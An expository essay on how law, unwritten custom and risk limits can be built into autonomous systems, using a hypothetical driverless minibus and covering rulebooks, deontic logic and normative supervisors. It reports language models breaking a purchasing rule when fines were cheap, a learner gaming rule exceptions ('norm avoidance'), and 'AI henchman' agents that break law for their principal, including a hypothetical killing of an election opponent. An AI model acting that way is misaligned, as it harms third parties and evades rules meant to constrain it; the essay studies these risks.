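# Encoding law, ritual and acceptable risk in autonomous decision systems

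## What it means to give a machine a community's rules

Autonomous decision systems are machines and programs that choose actions without a person approving each choice. Examples include driverless cars, programs that grant or refuse welfare benefits, ovens built to work within Jewish Sabbath law, and software agents that order goods for a company. They all operate among people who already limit what anyone may do through law, custom, ritual, and the level of risk they will accept. Engineers who want a system to respect those limits have to put them into a form it can act on.

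Several fields work on this, mostly separately. For about three decades, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many programs with different goals interact, have studied how to govern programs that can't be assumed to cooperate. In software engineering, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) treats all the norms in its title together, as requirements on a system, and calls them SLEEC norms. Its sources for these norms include laws, professional codes, religious doctrines and customs.

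### Stating the rule and getting it kept

Making a machine follow rules involves a normative problem, specifying how it should act, and a technical problem, ensuring that it complies. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*.

A hypothetical town runs a driverless minibus, which is subject to the same traffic law as other vehicles. The congregation that lives on Well Street closes it to vehicles on certain holy days, starting at sunset the evening before. The closure is a long-standing custom that no statute requires. When the council licensed the minibus, it required the chance of injuring a pedestrian to stay below one in ten million on any one trip.

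Suppose the engineers enter the closure as starting at midnight instead of sunset. The minibus can follow its instructions perfectly and still drive past people walking to evening prayers. This is a failure of specification, which better sensors will not fix. Now suppose the engineers enter sunset correctly, but a positioning error causes the minibus to record its location as one street away from where it is. This is a failure of compliance, because the specification is correct but the minibus does not follow it.

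The three limits on the minibus differ in more than content.

| | Traffic law | The closure of Well Street | The council's risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The legislature and the road authority | The congregation, over generations | Elected councillors, on engineers' advice |
| Where people record it | Statutes, signs, road markings | Memory and habit, perhaps a religious ruling | A condition in the operating licence |
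| Who may interpret it | Police at the roadside, courts in the end | Elders or clergy whom the congregation recognises | Council officers and the statisticians they rely on |
| What follows a breach | A fine or a prosecution | Reproach, people standing in the road, lost goodwill | Suspension of the licence |

The custom is unwritten, so the engineers have no text to copy, and the people entitled to say what it covers hold no public office. The risk limit is written down exactly, but nobody can see when it is breached. At 100 trips a day, a minibus running exactly at the limit would injure a pedestrian about once in 274 years, and one with ten times that risk would do so about once in 27 years. The council therefore cannot use the accident record to check whether the minibus complies, and has to rely on somebody's estimate.

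These limits are also local, contested and evolving. For the minibus, *local* means that a limit holds in one place or for one group. The closure covers Well Street but not the next street, and the next town may have no such custom. For a vehicle, the relevant place is at least a physical location. For a software agent, as Kolt and colleagues point out, it might be where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user lives, or where the people it affects live.

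*Contested* means that people with a stake in the limit disagree about it and nobody has settled the matter. Shopkeepers may want a shorter closure, two elders may differ on whether the closure covers a vehicle with no driver, and parents may think a limit of one in ten million is far too lax outside a school. *Evolving* means that the limit changes, and some changes are much harder to track than others. Sunset moves every day, but a table of times can account for that. The council may revise its number, but it will announce the change. If the congregation slowly moves away, however, the custom may lapse without anyone declaring it over.

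### Penalty, hard constraint, priority order

An automated planner usually chooses actions to maximize some quantity, called its objective. Here $V(a)$ is the value of an action $a$, such as fares earned or minutes saved, and $r(a)$ is how badly the action breaks a rule, with zero for full compliance. A designer can add the rule to the planner in three basic ways.

With a *penalty*, the planner maximises $V(a)-\lambda r(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of breach, so a large enough gain can outweigh a breach. A *hard constraint* limits the search to actions with $r(a)=0$, however much another action would gain. A *strict order of priority* ranks the rules, puts trip value below all of them, and uses each lower item only to break ties on those above it.

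A planner under hard constraints has no permitted action when every option breaks a rule. If the minibus is halfway along Well Street when the closure begins, and the closure forbids vehicles to be there at all, then driving on and parking are both breaches. Hard constraints give the planner no way to prefer one breach to the other.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) designed a priority scheme for the self-driving firm nuTonomy with this difficulty in mind. A rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, and a "rulebook" is a set of such rules with priorities among them. The scheme treats no outcome as infeasible, because a vehicle sometimes has only bad options and must still take the least bad. The score therefore has to reflect how serious a breach is. For a speed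 limit, a score of 1 for any speeding is little use once the car has broken the limit, whereas a score that multiplies the time spent above the limit by the excess speed will still be lower if the car slows down. If the Well Street rule were scored by minutes spent in the closed street, the stranded minibus would leave by the quickest way.

Censi and colleagues allow rules to be left unranked relative to each other, so developers can refine the order later. They also propose a base rulebook to which each region adds its own rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 follow-up, lists traffic law, local culture and consumer expectation as possible sources of its rules.

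Even under strict priority, the planner's behaviour depends a good deal on how each breach is measured. Suppose the minibus can reach the hospital through Well Street, which is closed for a holy day, with a pedestrian risk of 0.4 in ten million, or past the market, with a risk of 0.5 in ten million. Both risks are well under the council's limit. If pedestrian risk ranks first and the planner scores it raw, the minibus drives through the closed street to reduce the risk by 0.1 in ten million. The remedy is to score only the risk above the council's limit. Both routes then score zero, so the lower-ranked closure rule decides the route, and the minibus goes past the market.

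### A price and a prohibition

Suppose traffic law bars vehicles from a lane near the station during school hours. Taking the lane anyway is worth 12 to the operator, in the objective's units. The fine is 50 and the chance of detection is 20%, so the expected penalty is $0.2 \times 50 = 10$. A system that only weighs penalties will break the rule, because it comes out 2 ahead by doing so.

Raising the fine above 60, or the chance of detection above 24%, would reverse this choice, but a valuable enough trip would reverse it again. A worse problem is that the planner can search for conditions that lower the chance of detection. If wardens go off duty early and the chance falls to 5%, the expected fine is only 2.5. A designer can prevent this by subtracting the full 50 in the objective for every breach, detected or not. The minibus then stays out of the lane unless a trip is worth more than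 50. The closure of Well Street carries no fine, so a system built on legal penalties alone would assign no penalty to breaking that custom.

A penalty of this sort works as a price, whereas a prohibition rules out an act however much the actor would gain from it. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System*, credits the legal version of this distinction to Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*. A price makes the person who does harm bear its cost, which suits acts that are sometimes worth doing. De Geest's example is speeding, which is bad for society when the accident costs exceed the value of the time saved and good when they do not. A sanction is for acts the community wants stopped. The congregation on Well Street presumably does not think that a penalty of 10 makes the minibus's violation acceptable.

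Mentioning a price can change how people behave. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall when the centres removed the fine.

Some language models show a similar pattern. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as purchasing assistants under a regulation that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the expected fine was smaller than the saving. Compliance then fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for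 Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%. Each figure is based on at most 25 trials, so the small drops among the other models mean little, but falls of 66 and 52 points are unlikely to be chance. With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

That recovery also supports the view that prices are an adequate way to steer machines. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that liability and punishment will influence capable AI agents even if their training gives legal commands no weight, because sanctions affect how easily an agent can reach its goals. This may well be right where the sanction is large and likely. It is much less reassuring in the station lane case, where the calculation favors the wrong choice, and it is not reassuring at all in the Well Street case.

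### Blocking a breach or answering it afterwards

Besides choosing how to write a rule down, a designer chooses how to uphold it. *Regimentation* makes a violation impossible by construction, while *enforcement* detects violations and sanctions them afterwards. (*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) calls the two "regimented" and "regulated" enforcement.) Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives a roadside example in which concrete barriers stop a car, whereas a red light forbids it to go on without physically stopping it. A hard constraint in the minibus's planner is not a barrier in this sense, since a positioning error can still carry the minibus into Well Street. A separate device that cuts the motor at the corner comes closer, provided its own positioning is right.

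*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a hypothetical office building on a summer afternoon. The building can earn a payment from the electricity grid for using less power, so the program running it proposes to cut the cooling. An independent checker predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5 degrees. Adding its one-degree error margin gives 28.5, which is above the fixed ceiling of 28, so the command is blocked before it reaches the equipment. A milder plan with a worst case of 27.9 degrees goes through 28 seconds later. Compliance with the building's carbon budget is checked only afterwards, in an audit against metered data.

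Ghoroghi reserves blocking for harms that are immediate, that fall on people who cannot renegotiate, and that the checker can assess in time. The Well Street closure seems to meet those conditions. But *Governing Governance* (2017) raises two drawbacks of regimentation. Someone has to be able to build the block, and the block makes no allowance for exceptional cases, such as breaking the speed limit in an emergency. If a passenger stops breathing and the quickest way to the hospital is along Well Street, a minibus with a motor cut-off cannot take it, even if every elder allows it.

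### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted an assumption made so far, that people always know what counts as a breach. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart introduced the example of a rule that bars vehicles from a park in 1958 to show that rules have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he calls this property *open texture*, meaning that general words do not settle whether they apply to some unforeseen cases. Under the park rule, a motor car is plainly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car may or may not be.

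Hart traces the trouble to two handicaps. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their own aim is partly unformed as a result. Those who wanted a quiet park never decided between quiet and the children's toy cars, so there is no earlier decision to find, and someone has to choose when the case arises. One can fix the meaning of "vehicle" beforehand, but Hart thinks that settles future cases without knowing what they will involve. The driverless minibus is such a case for Well Street. A slow electric minibus may barely conflict with the custom if its purpose is to keep the street quiet and safe, but the missing driver may matter a great deal if the purpose is that nobody works on a holy day. The congregation may never have had to say which purpose the custom serves.

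Some rules are easier to settle in advance than others. Hart thought killing matters so much more than the circumstances around it that a community can forbid it in advance, with a few recognisable exceptions. The side of the road to drive on is arbitrary but easy to identify. Rules like these seem the best candidates for hard constraints.

Lawyers dispute how far the problem reaches. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart, imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could say whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for, which puts even the clear core in doubt. By contrast, Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, denies that law is by its nature more open than the language it is written in. On that view, a town could choose to apply its rules to the letter,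 and a machine that did the same would not be misreading them.

Designers and scholars have proposed five ways to proceed. One group would translate the limits into formulas, often in deontic logic (the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition), so that a computer can check them for conflicts before the minibus moves. Advocates of legal alignment would design the system to work from the law itself, with a language model reading statutes and precedents much as a lawyer does. Others would have the machine learn norms from what people do and what they punish, because so much custom is unwritten. A fourth group thinks the people a rule affects should settle its content, through a procedure they can accept, before anyone encodes it. Finally, some argue that certain rules should stay out of the code, so that when the minibus reaches the corner of Well Street on a doubtful day, it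 stops and asks a person.

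## Translating the rules into formal logic

Suppose the minibus's software contains a one-line rule that no vehicle may be in Well Street from sunset on the eve of a holy day until nightfall on the day itself. An elder who has never programmed could read that line, notice if it had "midnight" instead of "sunset", and get it corrected before the first holy day. If a large neural network had learned the custom instead, nobody could find the same mistake by reading, and people would discover it only when the minibus drove past them on their way to prayers.

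Formal rules are readable, and a computer can also check all the rules in a vehicle for conflicts, including combinations nobody would have thought to compare. If engineers also describe the vehicle's controller in a suitable notation, software can search every behaviour that the description allows, and either prove that a rule always holds or produce a run in which it fails. Road tests cannot prove this, because the vehicle could complete a thousand trips without breaking the rule and still break it on the next. The proof rules out a whole class of mistakes, although it covers only the described behaviour and not what happens on the street.

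### Statutes as programs

Programmers have been translating statutes for about four decades. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates much of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of if-then rules. Under section 1, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. To determine whether someone is a citizen, the program finds the rules whose conclusion is citizenship and works backwards through their conditions, prompting the user for any missing facts. The rules it used serve as an explanation of the answer.

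This kind of work is now called "rules as code" when public bodies do it or others do it for public use. OpenFisca, free software that began in France, stores tax and benefit rules as formulas and calculates what a household owes or can claim. In Catala, which Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021), the programmer writes each piece of code next to the article of law it translates. When the three translated the French family benefits this way, they found a bug in the official software. Tax and benefit law suits this approach because so much of it is already arithmetic. But legislatures still amend the law after somebody has coded it, and some automated benefit systems have done serious harm.

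### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The nationality program works out what is the case (who is a citizen), but a rule for the minibus has to state what ought to be the case and still make sense when the minibus breaks it. Deontic logic adds symbols for such rules. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, writes $O(p)$ for "$p$ is obligatory" and defines a prohibition as an obligation not to do something, $F(p)=O(\neg p)$. A conditional obligation, $O(p\mid q)$, means that $p$ is obligatory when $q$ is true. A violation is a case where $O(p)$ holds and $p$ is false.

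Permission can be weak or strong. An act has *weak* permission if no rule forbids it, as with bicycles on Well Street if nobody there has ever objected to them. An act has *strong* permission if someone has explicitly granted it, and this permission holds despite a general ban, as when the elders say that an ambulance may come through. Nobody can violate a permission, so an ambulance driver who takes another road has done nothing wrong.

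Standard deontic logic, the system students usually learn first, adds a few principles about how obligations combine. Every logical truth is obligatory. If $p$ is obligatory, and it is obligatory that $p$ implies $q$, then $q$ is obligatory too. No act is both obligatory and forbidden. Together, the first two principles mean that whatever follows logically from an obligation is also an obligation. This has an odd result known as Ross's paradox. "I post the letter" implies "I post the letter or burn it", so a duty to post a letter brings with it a duty to post it or burn it.

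### Duties that begin with a breach

The same principle causes much worse problems for rules about what to do after a breach, which logicians call *contrary-to-duty* rules. Suppose the congregation adds that any vehicle that ends up in the closed street must drive slowly, because children are walking in the road, and a positioning error has just brought the minibus into the street. Let $e$ stand for "the minibus is in Well Street during the closure" and $s$ for "the minibus drives slowly in Well Street during the closure".

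1. The minibus must stay out: $O(\neg e)$.
2. If it is in the street, it must drive there slowly: $e\rightarrow O(s)$.
3. It is in the street: $e$.
4. From 2 and 3, it must drive there slowly: $O(s)$.
5. Driving slowly in the street logically implies being in the street, so $O(s\rightarrow e)$.
6. From 4 and 5, it must be in the street: $O(e)$.

The minibus now has both a duty to be in a place and a duty not to be there, which standard deontic logic rules out. This makes the rules contradictory, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including a duty to drive fast. Yet nothing was wrong with what the congregation asked for. The puzzle is a milder version of one that Forrester published in 1984, in which a murderer ought to murder gently.

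Putting the whole second rule inside the obligation, as $O(e\rightarrow s)$, removes the contradiction but makes the rule useless, because no duty to drive slowly follows once the minibus is in the street. Worse, $O(\neg e)$ alone implies $O(e\rightarrow\text{anything})$, so "if in the street, drive fast" becomes obligatory too.

A better approach is to rank the possible outcomes. The best is that the minibus stays out of the street, the next best is that it enters and drives slowly, and the worst is that it enters and drives fast. $O(p\mid q)$ then means "$p$ is true in all the best outcomes among those where $q$ is true". The minibus stays out in the best outcomes overall, so it ought to stay out. It drives slowly in the best of the outcomes where it enters, so it ought to drive slowly given that it has entered. This creates no general duty to enter, because the minibus does not enter in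 any of the top-ranked outcomes.

The ranking has its own weakness. A planner needs a plain instruction for the next second, so it must get from "drive slowly, given that you are in the street" and "you are in the street" to "drive slowly", a step logicians call factual detachment. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) finds that logics based on preference orderings handle contrary-to-duty rules elegantly but struggle with this step. The example shows why, since the best outcome overall still has the minibus somewhere else. The paper's own logic allows obligations and prohibitions only over simple statements, writes conditional norms out explicitly and permits factual detachment. The agent then picks the decision with the smallest total weight of broken norms. The planner always gets an answer this way, but the weights add up like the penalties discussed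 earlier, so several light breaches may outweigh a grave one.

Neufeld also distinguishes two meanings of a contrary-to-duty rule. In the *compensatory* sense, keeping the second rule makes up for breaking the first, so one may break the first any number of times. In the *sub-ideal* sense, breaking the first rule is still wrong, and the second only stops matters from getting worse. The congregation surely means the sub-ideal sense. If an engineer coded the compensatory sense by mistake, the minibus could use Well Street at walking pace all through the holy day and still count as compliant.

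### Exceptions

Most real rules have exceptions, and people rarely think of them all at the start. A *defeasible* rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it, which lets an author add exceptions one at a time. For the ambulance, the rules might be:

- **Closure:** if Well Street is closed, a vehicle must stay out.
- **Ambulance:** if a vehicle is an ambulance answering a call, it may enter.
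- **Priority:** the ambulance rule beats the closure rule.

In the defeasible deontic logic that Neufeld uses, the computer accepts a conclusion if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is overridden. If the only known fact is that the street is closed, the computer concludes that the vehicle must stay out. If we then add the fact that the vehicle is an ambulance answering a call, the computer withdraws that conclusion. In classical logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Lawyers routinely reason with conclusions that new facts can cancel. For example, the British Nationality Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country has a parent who qualifies the child for citizenship, "unless the contrary is shown".

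The ambulance rule is a *defeater* in this logic. It blocks the ban without creating a duty, so the driver remains free to go another way. If the elders later decide that an ambulance going home empty should keep out, somebody can add a fourth line without changing the first three. Neufeld chose this logic partly because many of the more expressive deontic logics are slow to compute with, and few have working software.

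### From a principle to a rule with "unless"

All this assumes that the rules already exist. Unwritten customs and broad principles, such as respect for privacy, first have to be turned into rules. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out a procedure for this and apply it to a robot that helps people get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, understands speech and can open and close the curtains. Participants in the procedure include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers.

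The translation begins with a list of the principles that matter for the job, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. Each principle then needs a *proxy*, something specific enough for the robot to act on, which is matched to what the robot can do. The user's assent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can detect it through speech recognition. The first rule is therefore that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

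In the third stage, they look for ways the rule could violate another principle. Opening the curtains would, for example, take away a half-dressed user's privacy. In the fourth, they decide which principle matters more in that situation and write the answer as an exception. The robot opens the curtains *unless* the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why. In the last stage, they check the amended rule in the same way. A refusal might badly upset the user, so they add another exception: *unless* the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains. The group repeats the process until nobody raises anything new.

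Townsend and colleagues do not claim that this ever produces a complete list. They mention a further exception, for an undressed user at night with the lights off, when nobody outside could see in. They also decline to rank the principles permanently, and accept that some disagreements will remain after the discussion. One might well object to the resulting rule, under which the robot exposes a person who is both undressed and very upset. But a relative or a nurse can read the rule and make that objection, which is much harder to do with a learned habit.

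The next step is to turn the English into logic. "Unless" turns out to be slippery. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It is tempting to conclude that if Ana is in Rome she does not attend, but she may join remotely, and then the sentence is still true. They therefore read "$p$ unless $q$" as "if not $q$, then $p$", and let the words "in which case" settle what happens when $q$ is true. With $a$ for "the user asks", $d$ for "the user is dressed" and $h$ for "the user is highly distressed", the curtain rule becomes

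$$(a\wedge d\rightarrow o)\;\wedge\;(a\wedge\neg d\wedge\neg h\rightarrow n\wedge t)\;\wedge\;(a\wedge\neg d\wedge h\rightarrow o),$$

where $o$ is the duty to open the curtains, $n$ the duty not to, and $t$ the duty to tell the user why. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out whether a set of such rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete. In practice this means that no known method is fast for every large set, though some restricted forms of rule are easy.

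They also write the rule in two logic programming languages, which changes how it handles missing information in a way that is easy to miss. In classical logic, if the robot does not know whether the user is dressed or distressed, neither duty follows. In both programs, anything that cannot be established counts as false. A robot with a faulty camera therefore treats the user as undressed and calm, and keeps the curtains shut. That is probably the right way to fail in a bedroom. But on Well Street, a vehicle whose program treated "the street is closed" as false whenever the calendar failed to load would drive in even when the street was closed.

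### Looking for conflicts

Calinescu and colleagues extend the procedure with software that checks the finished rules, and demonstrate it on a home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes if the user is lying on the floor, but forbids the call for a few minutes if the user does not agree to it. The two rules can conflict if the user falls and refuses the call, and the smoke alarm then goes off, because the ban on calling can outlast the two-minute deadline.

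The checker finds this by translating both rules into a notation for events in time and searching the possible sequences of events. The suggested repair shortens the ban to one minute. With that change, a two-minute deadline that starts after the fall always ends later than the ban, so the robot has time to make the call.

A second tool checks all the rules together against a list of things the robot must remain able to do. It found a worse fault in the original rule. Someone who has passed out cannot agree to a call, so the robot would be forbidden to call for help when the user most needed it. The revised ban applies only when the user is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a new ability to tell whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

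Engineers can then check a model of the robot itself against the rules. In the example, they had let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The software returned a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and five ticks of the clock pass before it calls for help, exceeding the four-minute limit. The demonstration covers a single robot, with a fault chosen to illustrate the method, so it is only weak evidence of how often such checks would catch faults elsewhere.

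The minibus could face a similar conflict. Traffic law requires drivers to follow an official diversion, and roadworks by the market might send all traffic down Well Street during the closure. A checker that had both rules could report the clash months in advance, but it could not decide whether to follow the road authority or the congregation.

### Supervising a learned policy

Many autonomous systems learn what to do by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. Neufeld's *normative supervisor* is a separate program that sits between such a learner and its actions. At each step it turns the current situation into a list of facts, adds the relevant rules, and has a theorem prover work out which of the available actions would break one. It then removes those actions, and the learner takes the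 best of what remains:

$$\pi_N(x)\in\arg\max_{a\in A_N(x)}Q(x,a),$$

where $Q(x,a)$ is the long-run reward the learner expects from action $a$ in situation $x$, and $A_N(x)$ is the set of actions that the supervisor has left in. If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor leaves in those that break the fewest. The agent therefore always has something to do, unlike a planner under hard constraints.

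Neufeld tested this on simple computer games. In one, a merchant gathering wood and ore must not enter dangerous areas, but the map makes it impossible to avoid all of them. A contrary-to-duty rule requires the merchant to hand over its goods if attacked there. The supervised merchant crossed a dangerous area when it had no choice, gave up its goods when attacked, and later took the safe path when it had one. Neufeld had also tried and failed to get this behaviour from formulas in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events.

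The other tests used Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player scores extra points by eating ghosts at certain moments. The rule was not to eat them. In a small maze with one ghost, the supervised player ate none in 1,000 games, but it won only 46.6% of them, against 68.5% without the supervisor, and its average score fell from about 442 to 25. Neufeld attributes this to the cramped maze, where losing any option is often fatal. Results were much better in the full-sized maze, which had two ghosts. Under supervision, a player trained to hunt ghosts won 90.7% of its games and ate about 43 ghosts per 1,000 games, while a more cautiously trained player won 91.4% and ate about 20 per 1,000. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, with rule sets that rarely contained more than 50 rules.

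The supervisor files a report on every violation, and the reports show that the player ate ghosts only when it had no permitted move, nearly always because it was trapped between two of them. The supervisor worked correctly at each step, but it checks only one step ahead, so it did nothing to keep the player out of the trap. A minibus with the same supervisor could turn into Well Street behind a slow lorry a minute before sunset and be stuck there when the closure began. Neufeld's remedy is to also train the learner on a second score that falls whenever it breaks a rule. The dissertation concludes that training and supervision work best together.

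Counting violations is also a crude way to choose the lesser evil. If the minibus can either hit a pedestrian or stop on a double yellow line with its indicator off, hitting the pedestrian breaks fewer rules.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on this work with artificial advisers that argue over whether a norm applies in a given situation. The thesis also identifies a danger it calls *norm avoidance*, in which a learner games the norms themselves by exploiting their exceptions. Suppose a medical emergency on board lifts the closure, and the minibus registers an emergency whenever a passenger presses the alarm button. A learner rewarded for short trips might discover that braking hard near Well Street makes passengers press it. The minibus could then use the street without breaking the closure rule, and the supervisor would have nothing to report.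 Alcaraz proposes a way to discourage norm avoidance in reinforcement learning.

### Traffic rules over time

Traffic rules often concern a stretch of time, such as keeping a safe distance for as long as one follows another car. Temporal logic has an operator $G$ for "at all times" and an operator $F$ for "at some time". The rule about driving slowly in Well Street could read

$$G(\text{in the closed street}\rightarrow v\le 10),$$

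where $v$ is the speed in kilometres per hour. In *signal temporal logic*, a version that handles measured quantities, the formula gives a margin as well as a yes or no. If the minibus reaches at most 8 in the closed street, it has kept the rule with 2 to spare, and if it reaches 13 it has missed by 3. A planner can use that number to tell a near miss from a gross breach.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have translated rules on safe distance and overtaking into formal logic, working from German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), another survey, describes the same treatment of right of way at junctions without signals. It also covers TR2MTL, a system that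 uses a language model to do the translation. Motorway rules seem easier to translate. The second survey notes that extending the junction rules to complex urban traffic is still difficult. This presumably applies to Well Street.

Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks to settle which rule should give way when a vehicle cannot keep them all, which temporal formulas alone do not do. A rulebook scores each breach and sets priorities between rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driverless cars, gives each rule in a rulebook a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it. With three rules in a single line of priority, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule carries a larger penalty than breaking both of the others, which preserves the ranking. The weights are more questionable between rules that nobody has ranked against each other, because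 a rule gains weight whenever more minor rules are listed beneath it. Splitting one parking rule into three, for example, would make every rule above it seem more serious.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the existing rulebook method could judge a drive only afterwards, when the movements of other cars and pedestrians were known. A planner has to choose a path before it knows whether a child at the kerb will step out. The paper extends rulebooks so that a vehicle can compare possible paths in advance, under uncertainty about what others will do. The minibus needs this because the council's limit applies to the chance of an injury.

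### What counts as a vehicle

Even if they accept all of the above, critics of formal translation can still ask who defines "vehicle" or "emergency" for the computer. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes this difficulty in translating the United Kingdom's Highway Code rules on junctions, numbers 170 to 183, into Prolog and Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run as a program. Under rule 171, drivers wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off. The structure is easy to code. The car stops at the line, requests permission from the program to enter, and gets it if there is a safe gap. Human drivers know roughly what a safe gap is, but someone has to define it for the program. Most of the other rules are even vaguer, because they describe good driving without plainly requiring or forbidding anything.

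The usual reply is to write the definitions down as rules too. The philosopher John Searle introduced the idea of a *constitutive* rule, which has the form "in context $c$, $x$ counts as $y$". Neufeld gives the example of a hospital system where opening a certain file counts as violating a patient's privacy, and violating privacy is forbidden. A ban on opening the file would have the same effect but wouldn't give the reason. In another version of the Pac-Man test, the only duty was to be benevolent. Under two further rules, eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counted as eating a person. The player behaved just as it had under the direct ban on eating ghosts.

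Separating a rule from the definitions of its terms is useful for disputed and local norms. The rule closing Well Street can ban vehicles in one line, and a second line can state that a driverless minibus counts as a vehicle. The two elders who disagree can then see that they agree about the ban and differ only over the second line. A town with the same custom but a different view of driverless buses could keep the first line and change the second.

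But the definitions are also made of words. A definition might count a six-second gap as safe, which a car can measure, but that gap can be too short on ice. Adding ice to the definition would still not cover fog. The open texture that Hart described in rules therefore reappears in their definitions. Coders who start from the same statute can also define its terms differently.

Any program needs a default for cases its authors did not foresee, and the choice of default can greatly affect the results. In another of Neufeld's games, the merchant has a duty to be environmentally friendly. Cutting down trees counts as unfriendly, and so does picking up wood, with a limited exception. A default rule makes everything else count as friendly. If the game also had a river and the merchant learned to dump waste in it, the supervisor would record full compliance. With the opposite default, the merchant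 could hardly move, because every harmless act would have to be listed as friendly.

Some definitions are also missing from the written rules. The curtain rule depends on whether the user is "highly distressed", and in practice a classifier would decide that from a face or a voice, using a threshold above which a reading counts as high distress. That threshold is in effect a constitutive rule, yet it need not appear in any document that the carers, lawyers and users approved. Well Street has the same problem with plainer words such as "vehicle". If the elders cannot agree whether a driverless minibus is a vehicle, the software still needs an entry for it, and the engineer who fills it in decides the question for them.

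## Giving the system the law's text to interpret

A lawyer can usually say whether a driverless minibus is a vehicle, even when the statute never defines the word. The lawyer reads the surrounding sections, looks up how courts have treated similar machines, and predicts what a court would decide about this one. Large language models can already do some of this work. If they did it reliably, no engineer would have to define "vehicle" for the system, and nobody would have to encode the statute again each time the legislature amended it.

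In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should interpret the law's text and have a general motivation to obey it, instead of following a list of coded commands. They point out that earlier legal scholars mostly pictured programmers translating a few legal commands into code, because computers could not read ordinary legal prose. A current model can read a statute, search for recent amendments and cases, and consult a human lawyer when a question is hard.

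### Why obedience is not enough

They begin by defining an "AI agent" as a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. They accept that no such agent existed when they wrote, and that a statute would need a less demanding definition. But people commit crimes such as fraud, extortion and hacking in front of computers, so an agent like this could commit them too.

A loyal agent acts for the benefit of its principal, the person it works for, and follows that person's instructions. This definition doesn't settle whether the agent will break the law when doing so would serve the principal. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever doing so benefits its principal on balance. A henchman may still obey the law nearly all the time, like a drug smuggler who never speeds because a traffic stop could lead police to the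 drugs. The planner that weighed the fine for using the station lane against the gain was a henchman in this sense.

They expect henchmen to sell well, because every legal constraint on an agent limits what it can do for the customer. Criminals would also want one because it would not testify against its owner in return for a lighter sentence, and the owner could erase its memory.

They doubt that punishing the owners afterwards would be enough, though it would help. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to an agent, the company responsible may have no money, and the law often shields governments and officials from lawsuits. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent. The president could not be prosecuted for this under a contested reading of a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The order would still be unlawful,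 and a human soldier would have a duty to refuse it, but an AI henchman would consider only the absence of a penalty.

Because people design AI agents, the law can regulate the design. It already does something similar with companies. They can obtain a charter only for lawful purposes, and their directors breach their duties if they deliberately make the company break the law. A human agent's duty to obey also covers only lawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, the law should require an AI agent to pass an evaluation of its law-following before anyone may deploy it.

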